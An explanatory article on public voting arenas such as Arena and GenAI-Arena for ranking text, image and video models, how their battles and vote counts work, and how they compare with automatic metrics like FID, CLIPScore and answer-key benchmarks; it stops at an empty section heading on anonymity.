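# Crowdsourced voting arenas for comparing generative models, and what they add to fixed automatic metrics

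## What a voting arena is and how it came about

A voting arena is a public website that ranks generative models by its visitors' votes. A generative model is a computer program, trained on large collections of examples, that produces new text, images or video in response to a user's typed request, called a prompt. Companies that develop these models follow the rankings closely. *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026), Microsoft AI's announcement of a new image model, gives the model's rank in its title and first sentence.

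Chatbot Arena, the site that began the genre, opened in 2023 and was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, such as a question about tax law, a request for a poem or a piece of broken code. The site sends the prompt to two models and shows their outputs side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for the better output. The site reveals the names only after the vote, according to Arena's *How It Works*, and the visitor can then continue the conversation or start a new one. GenAI-Arena, which researchers at the University of Waterloo opened in 2024 for images and video, works in much the same way. In an example from *GenAI Arena*, by Jiang, Ku and colleagues, the prompt is "A woman in a purple snow jacket is skiing", and the visitor compares two generated versions of the scene.

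A battle consists of one prompt, two anonymous outputs and one visitor's vote. A single battle is weak evidence about either model, since the visitor may have unusual taste or the prompt may happen to suit one of the two. The site therefore estimates each model's strength from the battles of many visitors. The ranking, or leaderboard, lists the models in order of estimated strength.

### Where arenas stand among benchmarks

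A benchmark is a standard test that researchers give to many models to compare them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts benchmarks by the source of their questions and by how answers are scored. The questions are either static (fixed in advance and the same for every model) or live (new ones keep arriving). The score is based on either a ground truth, meaning a known right answer, or human preference.

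| | Static questions | Live questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground truth** | MMLU | Codeforces weekly contests |
| **Human preference** | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, with an answer key. Codeforces is a website for competitive programming that publishes new problems for each contest, and a program either passes the test cases or fails them. MT-Bench has a fixed list of open-ended questions. It only approximately fits the preference row, because the AI model GPT-4 judges the answers instead of a human.

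When Chiang and colleagues wrote, most testing of language models took place in the upper left cell, which they attribute to such tests being cheap and reproducible. Anyone can give the same questions to a later model and compare the scores. They raise three objections to these tests. First, closed questions do not resemble the open, back-and-forth way people use a chatbot. Second, once a test circulates on the web, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination, and a high score may then reflect recall more than ability. Third, many complex tasks have no single right answer, so nobody can write an answer key for them.

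Of these objections, the lack of a right answer is the main one that makes human preference necessary. A programming contest avoids most contamination while keeping a ground truth, and MT-Bench asks open-ended questions from a fixed list. An arena has neither a fixed list nor a ground truth, which lets it cover requests that no test author thought of. Unlike a static test with a ground truth, however, it cannot judge a new model under the same conditions as last year's, because the voters have changed, and a majority of votes for an answer does not establish that the answer is correct.

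### Why voters compare instead of grading

Chiang and colleagues decided against asking arena visitors to mark each output out of ten because so many different people would have to share one grading standard. If one visitor gives a competent answer a seven and another gives it a nine, the gap may reflect only their grading habits. A research team that pays a small group of raters can write instructions, work through examples with them and check their marks against one another, but an arena's visitors are strangers who may come only once.

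Voters who compare two outputs don't need to share a rating scale. A harsh grader and a generous one who prefer the same output cast the same vote. Voting is also quick, which matters on a site where voters are unpaid and come mainly to use the models for free.

A vote records which output a visitor preferred but not by how much, so a narrow preference counts the same as an overwhelming one. It also does not record whether the preferred output was any good, so the sites let visitors reject both. First place in an arena means that voters tended to prefer that model to the others on offer. If every model improved equally, the ranking would stay the same. Visitors no longer need to agree on what a score of seven means, but they may still want different things, such as accuracy or a pleasant tone.

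In *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, the research collective that built the first arena, also set three practical requirements for ranking models from comparisons. The ranking should work even when there are too many models to test every pair, a new model should find its place after relatively few trials, and any two models should come out either in order or tied. The first requirement has since become more pressing, as the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 form 90,951 possible pairs. A ranking on that scale has to infer how two models compare from their battles against others, and LMSYS at first did this with the Elo rating system from chess.

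### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

In early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, new open-source chat models were appearing every week, and researchers had no good way to tell which were better. LMSYS had released one of these models, Vicuna, and tested it by having GPT-4 write the questions and judge the answers, but that method made it hard to keep adding models to a common scale. So LMSYS put nine open models on a public website in late April 2023 and collected about 4,700 valid votes in roughly a week. Vicuna, the organisers' own model, came first, so it is important that voters could not see the models' names.

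All nine names are still on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026, in places 393 to 427. Vicuna is still ahead of the other eight, and StableLM, last in 2023, is last of all. Between them, only the neighbours Alpaca and OpenAssistant have swapped places. The later ranking illustrates a relative scale well, because the order within the group has barely changed while nearly four hundred models have entered above it. It does not independently confirm the first result, since it may well include the early votes.

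By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users. One of the other collections of human preferences at the time was larger. Chiang and colleagues list a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 338,704 conversations, but those came from 143 people. The arena added votes from far more people, each with their own prompts.

The format soon spread beyond chat. Jiang and colleagues call Chatbot Arena the pioneer and mention successors for synthetic speech and for models that answer questions about images. Their own GenAI-Arena has collected votes since 11 February 2024 on generating images from text, editing images according to instructions, and generating videos from text. They built it because they were dissatisfied with the automatic scores then used for images and video, which they thought missed much of what users care about. By late October 2024, the site had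 35 open-source models and more than 9,000 votes, with 6,300 for image generation and fewer than about 3,000 for editing and video together.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, opened another image arena in 2024. It asked voters which image best represents the prompt, a narrower question than which image is better. A beautiful image that ignores half the prompt could do badly on this question even if voters would have chosen it as the better image. The arena also showed each voter a personal ranking after 30 choices.

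Chatbot Arena moved to its own website in September 2024. LMSYS gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons in *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In spring 2025 the project became a company called LMArena, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*.

Arena then expanded, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). It added leaderboards for video and for search (chatbots that look things up on the web) on 6 August 2025. Its existing arena for web pages moved to a new system, Code Arena, that November. Users there ask for a website and choose between two working versions, so both the page's appearance and whether it functions as intended can affect the vote, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* points out. An arena for questions about uploaded PDF files followed in March 2026.

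Arena dropped "LM", for language model, from its name on 28 January 2026 (Arena, 2026), explaining that the letters no longer described the site. The word "arena" also fits the newest additions only loosely. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026 for models that carry out long tasks with tools, ranks them by both preference votes and what happens during the work, such as retries and file downloads.

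### How large the arenas are

Arena's text leaderboard had 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026. The most recent full totals for its other large leaderboards are older. Text-to-image had 4,269,684 votes across 42 models on 19 January 2026, and has since grown to 88 models. Text-to-video had 420,893 votes across 39 models on 12 May 2026, and search had 247,944 votes across 22 models on 25 February 2026.

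In June 2026 the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that the platform as a whole had more than 82 million votes, along with more than 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. The four leaderboards above add up to only about 14 million votes. Some of the difference must come from the remaining leaderboards, such as image editing and vision, and some may come from votes that are never counted in a ranking. For instance, visitors can compare two models whose names they know, but LMArena said in 2025 that it leaves these votes out of the leaderboards. A filter against repeated prompts also removed about a tenth of all submitted votes in July 2025.

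Other websites give widely different totals, apparently because they count different things. Contrary Research reports over 3.5 million votes for LMArena in September 2025. Five months later, OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) counts over 28 million, but that total combines five categories of image, video and vision models from two platforms, Arena and Artificial Analysis, and excludes text chat.

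Even Arena's own vote counts are easy to misread. On one day in November 2026, the text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes, but Arena showed 3,086,586 for the same 427 models under the heading "Software & IT Services", because that view includes only one category of prompts. The 953,510 votes shown for text-to-image a week later also cover only the art category. Adding up the votes listed for each model gives too high a total, because every battle between two listed models is counted twice. For the image leaderboard of January 2026, the sum is about 6.5 million, well above the stated total. In August 2025, the totals changed without any new votes when LMArena began to include battles involving models it no longer listed.

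A platform's total vote count is therefore little help in judging how firm any one ranking is. Each model's own vote count is more useful, and these counts vary enormously. On LMArena in January 2026, one Google image model had 717,212 votes, while a model from Z.ai on the same leaderboard had 2,929. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* listed 13,645 votes for its leading model in autumn 2026, more than the roughly 9,000 that GenAI-Arena reported for all its models across three tasks.

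## What fixed automatic metrics measure, and what they miss

Collecting votes takes time and a large audience. A fixed automatic metric requires neither, because a computer calculates the score from a set formula or an answer key, without human judges. Researchers compared image and video models this way for years before arenas existed. Jiang and colleagues, who built GenAI-Arena, found several of these metrics inadequate, including PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID, CLIPScore and FVD. Some of these measure how close an output is to a particular picture, some how closely a large set of outputs resembles real photographs, and some how well an image fits its prompt. Arena visitors instead judge which of two outputs is better, so a metric can correctly measure what it was designed to measure and still disagree with the votes.

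### Closeness to a reference image

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all need a reference, meaning a correct picture to compare the output with. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) works pixel by pixel. Each pixel has a brightness from 0 to 255, and the mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference in brightness between the two images:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If every pixel is off by 10, the MSE is 100 and the PSNR is about 28 decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match. But a large difference in pixel values can look small to a viewer. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The PSNR drops to 0, the lowest possible value, although a viewer would see the same stripes.

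SSIM (structural similarity) compares small patches instead of single pixels. For a patch from each image, it uses the average brightness (μ₁ and μ₂), the variance in brightness (σ₁² and σ₂²) and the covariance σ₁₂, which is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)(2σ₁₂ + b) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + a)(σ₁² + σ₂² + b)]

The small constants a and b prevent division by zero. Two identical patches score 1. The image's score is the average of its patch scores.

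LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses, called features. It squares the differences between the features, weights them and adds them up, so a lower value means the images are more similar. The weights come from human judgements of similarity, but LPIPS agrees only moderately with people. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.43 between LPIPS rankings of generated images and human rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Further tuning to human rankings raised the correlation to 0.52.

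Comparing an output with a reference image makes sense when there is an original to recover, as in compressing a photograph or repairing a damaged one. But thousands of different images could satisfy a request for a woman skiing in a purple snow jacket, so there is no single correct image to compare against. In image editing, if the user's own photograph were the reference, a model that ignored the instruction and returned the photograph unchanged would get a perfect score.

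An image's similarity to a reference can be misleading even when the task has a correct answer. *Thinking in Pictures* (2026) is a benchmark of image tasks that require reasoning, with an answer image for each. It includes LPIPS among its scores but warns that such metrics measure visual proximity whether or not the reasoning is correct. If the task were to draw a path through a maze, for instance, a path that cut through one wall would differ from the right answer by only a few pixels.

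### Realism of a whole set of images

When no single image is correct, researchers can still check whether a model's images as a group look like real ones. The two best-known metrics of this kind rely on Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

The older of them, the Inception Score, uses the classifier's guesses. For each generated image x, the classifier gives a probability p(y|x) to every category y, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". Averaging these over all the images gives p(y), the overall mix of categories. The score is then

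Inception Score = exp( average over images of Σ p(y|x) × log[ p(y|x) / p(y) ] )

The Inception Score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images fall into many categories. It ranges from 1, when every image produces the same probabilities, to 1,000, when the classifier is completely confident and the images are spread evenly over all 1,000 categories. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the formula does not use real images. A model could therefore get the top score by producing one recognisable picture per category over and over. *AEGIS* (2026) adds that the score may be less sensitive for current models because their images often fall outside the classifier's categories.

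Heusel and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) as an improvement. They passed real images through Inception-v3 and recorded the features from a late layer, 2,048 numbers per image. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. For each of the two sets they computed the mean of the features (m₁ for generated, m₂ for real) and their covariance matrix (C₁ and C₂), which describes how widely the features vary and which of them vary together. The distance is

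FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the means. The second term compares the covariances, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value is better, and 0 means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

The formula is simpler with one feature instead of 2,048, because each covariance matrix is then a single variance and the second term reduces to the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the real images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 across the generated images. The FID is (1 − 0)² + (1 − 2)² = 2, with the difference in means and the generated images' excess variation each contributing 1.

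A different model could also reach 2 with exactly the right variance and a mean of about 1.41. The number alone does not separate the two cases. *CADMA* (2026) similarly objects that when one model has a better FID than another, it is unclear whether fidelity (how real each image looks) or diversity (how much the images vary) has improved.

FID also ignores everything about the features except their mean and covariance. Suppose a single feature of the real images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A model that gave half its images the value −1 and half +1 would match that mean and variance and get a perfect FID of 0, even though most of the real values lie between −1 and +1, where the model produces nothing. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) built a two-dimensional version of this case by moving four clusters of points further and further apart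 while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed. The computed distance stayed at 0 throughout. The formula gives a true Fréchet distance only if the features follow a multidimensional bell curve. The researchers applied three statistical tests of that assumption to the features of a standard set of 30,000 photographs, and all three firmly rejected it.

Some problems with FID come from how researchers compute it. *TRIG* (2026) cites Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, who showed that resizing or compressing the images changes FID, and Chong and Forsyth, who showed that the estimate has a bias whose size depends on the model. Changing the number of images can therefore change which model scores better.

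For a comparison with voting, though, the most important limit is that FID describes a set of pictures rather than a single one. If we applied the formula to one picture in the one-feature example, a picture with feature value x would have mean x and variance 0, so its distance from the real images would be x² + 1. The best picture would be the one with x = 0, the average value. The score would measure how typical the picture is, not whether anyone would like it. The formula also doesn't include the prompt, so giving each of 50,000 good pictures to the wrong user would not change a model's FID.

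In one battle that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, the prompt asked for a cute dog playing with a ball. One model drew two dogs, and the visitor voted for the other model's picture. FID could be used to compare the two models over tens of thousands of images, but not to decide which of these two pictures was better.

FVD (Fréchet video distance) extends the method to video. It applies the same formula to features from a network that processes whole clips, so movement affects the score as well as the look of each frame. Like the original method, it scores a set of outputs, so it can't be used to determine which of two videos better answers a user's request.

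### Agreement with the prompt

CLIPScore does work on a single image. It relies on CLIP, a pair of neural networks that learned from 400 million images and their captions on the web. One network turns an image into a list of numbers and the other does the same for a text, and training pushed the lists for matching pairs to point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two lists is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, defined the metric as

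CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, text), 0)

The cosines observed in practice ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so CLIPScore multiplies them by 2.5 to stretch this range to roughly 0 to 1. A cosine of 0.3 becomes a score of 0.75.

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore for a different job, judging computer-written captions for existing photographs. It did well at this, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with one set of expert ratings. SPICE, an established metric, had a correlation of 0.45, even though it could compare each caption with several written by humans and CLIPScore could not. CLIPScore had more trouble detecting small errors. In a test with 32,000 images, each image had a true caption and a copy with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" in place of "motorcycle". CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score 87% of the time.

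Other researchers then used the metric to judge images against a fixed text. CLIPSIM similarly compares text with the frames of a video. This change matters because a captioning system starts from a real photograph, whereas an image generator can produce pictures unlike anything in CLIP's training data. A developer can also train the generator to produce images that get high CLIP scores.

### How far the metrics agree with people

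The first evidence for FID came from a test in which Heusel and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of faces. FID rose steadily with the damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated or moved in the wrong direction. The test showed that FID registers obvious damage to real photographs, but not whether it can rank good image models whose faults are more subtle.

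In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) compared 17 metrics with how often people mistook generated images for real ones. They generated images with 41 models across four datasets, including faces, bedrooms and the ImageNet categories. More than 1,000 paid participants saw one image at a time and decided whether it was real or generated, giving 207,000 answers in all. A model did well if people often mistook its images for real ones.

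No commonly used metric closely matched participants' judgements on the three more complex datasets. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps, fooled people most often on three of the four datasets. Yet on FID they often ranked below GANs, an older type of model trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Realistic but repetitive images can also lead to a poor FID score, but Stein and colleagues measured variety separately and found that it did not explain the disagreement.

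They traced much of the problem to Inception-v3. Their maps showed that the regions of a portrait that affected the distance were mostly outside the face, presumably because the classifier had learned to name objects. Replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, which learned from a much wider range of images without category labels, largely restored the agreement with people. The Fréchet formula worked reasonably well once it had better features to compare, so the result supports a criticism of Inception-v3's features rather than the broader claim that formulas cannot measure realism.

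Stein's participants judged only realism, and the images had no prompts. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues tested four text-to-image models. Each model generated an image for each of 1,000 photograph captions, and the original photographs were included for comparison. Three paid raters scored every image from 1 to 5 for how real it looked and how well it matched the caption.

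| | Realism, by people | Match with caption, by people | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 4.49 | 4.78 | – | 0.76 |
| Stable Diffusion | 3.09 | 4.35 | 32.19 | 0.78 |
| GLIDE | 2.56 | 2.96 | 39.80 | 0.68 |
| CogView2 | 2.19 | 3.55 | 29.57 | 0.68 |
| LAFITE | 1.77 | 3.73 | 34.46 | 0.82 |

CogView2 has the best FID but came third of the four models for realism, and GLIDE has the worst FID but came second. FID puts three of the six possible pairs of models in the same order as the raters did, which is no better than chance. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the table does show that choosing by FID alone could mean picking a model that raters found less realistic than two of the others.

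CLIPScore's record is more mixed than its critics suggest. It correctly ranks Stable Diffusion and LAFITE above the other two models for matching the caption. But it puts LAFITE first and scores both above the real photographs, which people rated highest. LAFITE's developers used CLIP to train it, which probably raised its score. Stable Diffusion didn't have that advantage, so Otani and colleagues concluded that CLIPScore could no longer distinguish between good models. A smaller comparison, *TeTIm-Eval* (2022), found that CLIPScore was consistent with human results on 300 image-text pairs.

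The experiment by Jayasumana and colleagues comes closest to an arena battle. They made a deliberately worse version of the image model Muse by cutting its refinement short. Both versions generated images for all 1,633 prompts in a public collection, using the same random starting points so that the two images in each pair had similar content. Three raters compared each pair without knowing which version was which. They preferred the full version 92.5% of the time and the shortened one 6.9%. Yet the shortened version had the better (lower) FID, at 18.42 compared with 21.40 for the full version.

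This is a striking failure, but we can't infer from it how often FID fails. Every shortened version of Muse the team tried had a better FID than the full one, so they had reason to expect raters to disagree with FID. They were also proposing a replacement, CMMD, which compares CLIP features without assuming they follow a bell curve and agreed with the raters in this test.

More recent comparisons have found moderate correlations. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) includes a study in which people chose which of two groups of images better matched the diversity of a reference group. The correlation with their choices was 0.50 for FID and 0.49 for CLIPScore. FID was designed partly to capture diversity, so 0.50 is unimpressive, though well above zero.

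None of these studies used arena votes. Jiang and colleagues write that automatic metrics correlate poorly with human preferences, but the main text of their paper does not test this on GenAI-Arena's own votes, which they used instead to test AI models as judges. CLIPScore would have been easier to check than FID. It needs only a prompt and an image, so they could have compared the higher-scoring image in each battle with the voter's choice. For FID, they could have generated a large set of images with each of the 16 text-to-image models and compared the resulting ranking with the leaderboard. The case against the older metrics therefore rests on judgments from paid raters who answered narrower questions, mostly about models that are now several years old.

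Criticism has continued with newer models. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GenArena*, say that FID and CLIPScore often miss aesthetics and the finer details of a prompt. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation in the New Era*, argue that evaluations overestimate progress because they give more weight to how a picture looks than to whether its structure and physics make sense. This criticism could also apply to votes, if visitors choose the more attractive picture without checking its structure and physics.

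The metrics are still widely used. *CADMA*, from November 2026, describes FID as the dominant benchmark for image generation. *CFG-Ctrl* (2026), which proposes a way of steering image models, reports FID and CLIPScore alongside several scores from models trained on human preferences.

### Answer keys for text

For language models, the usual fixed metric is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Chiang and colleagues list MMLU, a multiple-choice test; GSM-8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. A computer can mark all three because the answers are letters, numbers or programs that can be run against tests.

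That requirement also limits what the tests can measure. If a user wants help softening an angry email to a landlord, a program can check that the new version is under 100 words and still mentions the broken boiler, but not whether the tone is right. One older solution is to compare the output with a text that a person wrote. BLEU, for example, counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. Hessel and colleagues give the example of image captions, where a good caption in unexpected words scores badly and a wrong one in familiar words can score well. BLEU's correlation with the expert ratings mentioned above was 0.31.

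Contamination inflates scores by an amount that outsiders usually cannot work out. A model that can solve 60% of a test's problems unaided would score 68% if it had memorised the answers to a fifth of them, because it would get all of those right and 60% of the rest. It would then rank above a more capable model that can solve 65% and has seen none of the questions.

A test becomes saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. On a test with 500 questions, the gap between 97% and 98% is five questions, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the answer key, and a model could gain points on those questions only by giving the wrong answer. Arena battles have no maximum score, because visitors can still prefer one excellent answer to another. But if visitors can no longer tell two models apart, their votes will split about evenly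 and the arena will not separate the models either.

Image metrics have similar problems. CLIPScore had saturated by the time Stable Diffusion's images scored higher than real photographs. Training a generator with CLIP also resembles contamination, because the developers have prepared the model for the metric later used to evaluate it.

### What fixed metrics do better

The most obvious advantage of automatic metrics is that they are faster and cheaper than human ratings. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 image-text pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, the 5,000 images in Otani's main experiment would take 75 seconds, whereas the human ratings took 30 hours and cost $750, at five cents each. An arena does not pay its voters, but it has to attract them and run the models for them.

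A formula also gives the same result each time if everyone uses the same images, settings and software. Human ratings are less consistent. In a pilot study, Otani and colleagues first asked raters to judge image quality on a five-point scale with ordinary labels, and the raters barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.18 for realism and 0.07 for the match with the caption, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More precise questions raised these figures to 0.39 and 0.26. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of combining image models, defends automatic metrics as a reproducible baseline where large human studies are not feasible, while acknowledging the doubts about FID.

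Developers can use such a metric while a model is still in training. Heusel and colleagues computed FID every 1,000 training steps for one type of model and stopped training when the score stopped improving. In some runs FID began to rise again, a sign that further training was making the model worse. An arena could not collect new votes on hundreds of intermediate versions, most of which no visitor would want to use.

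A fixed metric can catch errors that a person comparing two outputs may miss. If two models give different answers to a long calculation, an answer key shows which is right, while a voter would have to do the calculation or trust the more convincing explanation. Automatic tests can also catch a program that looks tidy but fails on an unusual input. The narrowness of these tests is useful here because a wrong answer gets no credit for being well written.

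Some faults, such as a lack of variety, appear only across many outputs. Stein and colleagues tested an image model, DiT, with a setting that made its pictures more realistic but less varied. People mistook these pictures for real ones more often than those from ordinary DiT, but the version of FID that used DINOv2 features gave them a worse score because they were less varied. An arena visitor sees only one picture from each model, so they can't tell whether other users are getting nearly the same one. Metrics such as precision and recall try to score fidelity and diversity separately, though Stein and colleagues found that neither fully separates the two.

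Copying is another such fault. Stein and colleagues measured the pixel distance between generated images and training images on CIFAR10, a dataset of very small images, and found that most models reproduced some training images exactly. With some tuning, this simple comparison worked better than the metrics other researchers had designed to detect memorisation, which were unreliable. A voter who has never seen the training data would take a copied image for an original, and might well prefer it.

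## How a battle is run, from prompt to counted vote

A visitor to GenAI-Arena first chooses whether to generate an image, edit one or generate a video, then types a prompt. The site picks two models at random from those that can do the task and shows their outputs side by side with four options: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names stay hidden until the visitor votes, and Jiang and colleagues discard the vote if a name appears before then.

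Of the four voting options, the last two let voters distinguish a pair of equally good outputs from a pair of equally poor ones. One visitor, for example, asked for a picture of a fish eating a pelican and rejected both results. Chatbot Arena has the same four options.

Some arenas also let visitors say how strong their preference is. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese arena with six options, where visitors can call an output either better or much better. Ties and double rejections made up 15% of its votes, compared with 36% in a sample from Chatbot Arena. The team attributes the difference mostly to the extra options, which let a hesitant visitor record a slight preference instead of a tie. But the two sites also differ in their users, languages and models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the options. The ranking barely changed when the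 team ignored how strong each preference was.

### Making the outputs comparable

A voter may prefer one picture because of how the model was run. Image models have many settings, such as the number of steps used to refine a picture, and research teams publish their models with their own code and defaults. Jiang and colleagues therefore rewrote the code in one format and fixed each model's settings and the prompt format, so that nobody could adjust a model to suit a particular request.

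Each model uses the same settings for every prompt, but the team looked for the settings at which each model did best, and these vary widely. The image model SDXL takes 50 steps, while SDXL-Turbo, a version built for speed, takes one. The video model ModelScope produces frames of 256 by 256 pixels, while CogVideoX-2B produces frames of 480 by 720, about five times as many pixels. A voter who prefers the sharper clip is responding to a real difference between the models, but not necessarily to how well they followed the prompt.

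The team's video code also fixes the random seed, the number that determines the noise from which a model starts. Others can then reproduce a clip by giving the same model the same prompt. Voters judge a single attempt from each model, whereas someone outside an arena who dislikes a picture can ask for more and keep the best.

GenAI-Arena ranks the models as the Waterloo team ran them, with fixed settings, and these may differ from the products people use. A commercial service may use other settings, rewrite the prompt or sharpen the picture.

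Arena leaves more of this to the provider, the company or laboratory that supplies the model. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a provider may choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's words. This can bring the test closer to the commercial product. It also lets the provider tailor the model to arena voters, for example by instructing it to give fuller answers. The policy does not require the provider to give its customers the same system prompt.

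The company that hosts a model can also affect its output. According to Arena's records, LMArena listed the image model Seedream 4 separately for its developer, ByteDance, and for the hosting company fal.ai in September 2025. In August 2026 it replaced the scores of two Cosmos3 image models on fal.ai with scores from the developer's own service. Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* distinguishes services that run the full original model from those that alter it to save time or money. Artificial Analysis labels the altered versions and may leave them out of its default ranking.

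Some models in Arena's video arena produce sound and others don't. The site pairs them at random, so a visitor may have to choose between a clip with a soundtrack and a silent one. Artificial Analysis ranks video with and without sound separately, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. This avoids the unequal comparison, but it also means the votes can't measure how much people value sound.

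Listeners tend to prefer the louder of two recordings, so music arenas have to account for loudness. According to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), Artificial Analysis adjusts its music tracks to about the same loudness and removes metadata about the provider.

Models may also need different inputs. In GenAI-Arena's image-editing task, some methods work from descriptions of the picture before and after the change, and others follow an instruction. One of its published battles therefore includes a description of three zebras on a plain, a description of the same scene with mountains behind them, and an instruction to add the mountains.

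Some music models accept lyrics or a desired length, and others do not. *Music Arena* (2025) uses the AI model GPT-4o to turn a user's request into the settings each model accepts, and to write lyrics if the request implies a song. A listener who dislikes the lyrics may therefore vote against a music model for words that GPT-4o wrote. Artificial Analysis asks each music system to write its own lyrics, so its voters judge each system's songwriting as well as its sound.

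### The wait for images and video

A chatbot can start answering in less than a second, but on GenAI-Arena one image or video usually took between 5 and 120 seconds to generate. Two of the nine image-editing methods took 120 seconds, and 15 of the 36 possible pairs include at least one of them. With random pairing, about 42% of editing battles would therefore keep the visitor waiting two minutes. Visitors who leave before the images appear cast no vote.

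Jiang and colleagues responded with GenAI-Museum, a store of prompts with the outputs each model had already produced for them. A visitor who presses "Random Sample" immediately gets a stored prompt and two of its outputs. The first prompts came from two existing test collections, ImagenHub and VBench. The team periodically adds prompts from recent visitors after filtering out sexual and other unsafe content.

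The store saves computing time as well as waiting time. The site had 16 text-to-image models, which form 120 pairs. Running one battle for every pair on the same prompt would take 240 new images, but with stored outputs it takes only 16. The team could also use the store to even out the votes by gradually collecting battles between all the models on each prompt. In 2024, however, the site still paired models at random, and the number of battles per pair was uneven. The leading image model, Playground V2.5, had 93 battles against SDXL-Turbo and about 50 against each of the others.

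The main drawback of stored prompts is that visitors no longer judge pictures made from their own. Someone who needs a poster for a school play knows what it should show and can tell when a picture is unusable, but someone given a stranger's prompt can only judge how well each picture fits the words or which one looks nicer. Stored prompts also bring back the risk of contamination, since the first of them came from public collections. The benefit is that using them lets an arena test a new model on the same prompts as the older ones.

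Other arenas also supply the prompts themselves. Artificial Analysis shows voters a prompt along with the images, according to *Image Generators in the Arena*. FlagEval-Arena generates its videos in advance from a varied set of prompts, because Zheng and colleagues found that generating them while visitors waited took too long.

Arena instead has video users wait while it generates clips from their own prompts. According to Arena (2026), a battle can take up to 10 minutes to produce two clips, which usually last five to eight seconds, and the site notifies the user when they are ready. The user must log in and watch both clips before voting. The site allows two generations a day, so one account can cast at most two video votes a day. This limit makes it hard for one enthusiast to dominate the ranking, but each user's votes accumulate slowly.

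Waiting can affect text battles too. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. When Zheng and colleagues first added them to their arena, users strongly preferred models that answered sooner, so the votes reflected speed as well as answer quality. The team then created a separate mode for patient users with harder questions.

In February 2026 Arena tried another remedy, a button that replaces two slow models with faster ones before any text appears. It is available only for some messages, according to Arena (2026). A user who presses it never votes on the slower pair, so slow models may avoid some votes against them for being slow. The votes they do receive come from people willing to wait.

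### Free prompts and longer conversations

Chatbot Arena had less need for stored outputs, and its organisers decided against preset prompts. Chiang and colleagues expected people to take part more readily if they could ask whatever they liked, and wanted requests that resembled real use. An empty text box can put off newcomers, so FlagEval-Arena shows a few sample prompts that they can use or learn from. Arena's own image site also had some ready-made prompts, and until February 2026 its leaderboard could separate their results from those for user-written prompts.

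A Chatbot Arena visitor who can't decide after the first answers can keep talking to both models until one seems better. Someone might ask for a week's dinner plan, then mention that a guest is allergic to nuts and check which model keeps nuts out of the whole plan. An image battle with one prompt and one picture from each model can't test how well the models handle follow-up messages.

Most conversations ended after one turn, meaning one message from the user and the replies to it. By January 2024 the average was 1.3 turns, so at most about 30% of conversations had a second turn. The vote covers the whole conversation, so it does not record whether the visitor preferred a model for its first answer or its last.

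Arena still has the same two models answer every follow-up message until the user votes, then draws two new ones for the next message, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). A long chat can therefore contain several battles, with the later ones starting from text that other models wrote, although Arena's *FAQ* warns that the earlier conversation may not carry over when the models change.

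### Keeping the models anonymous

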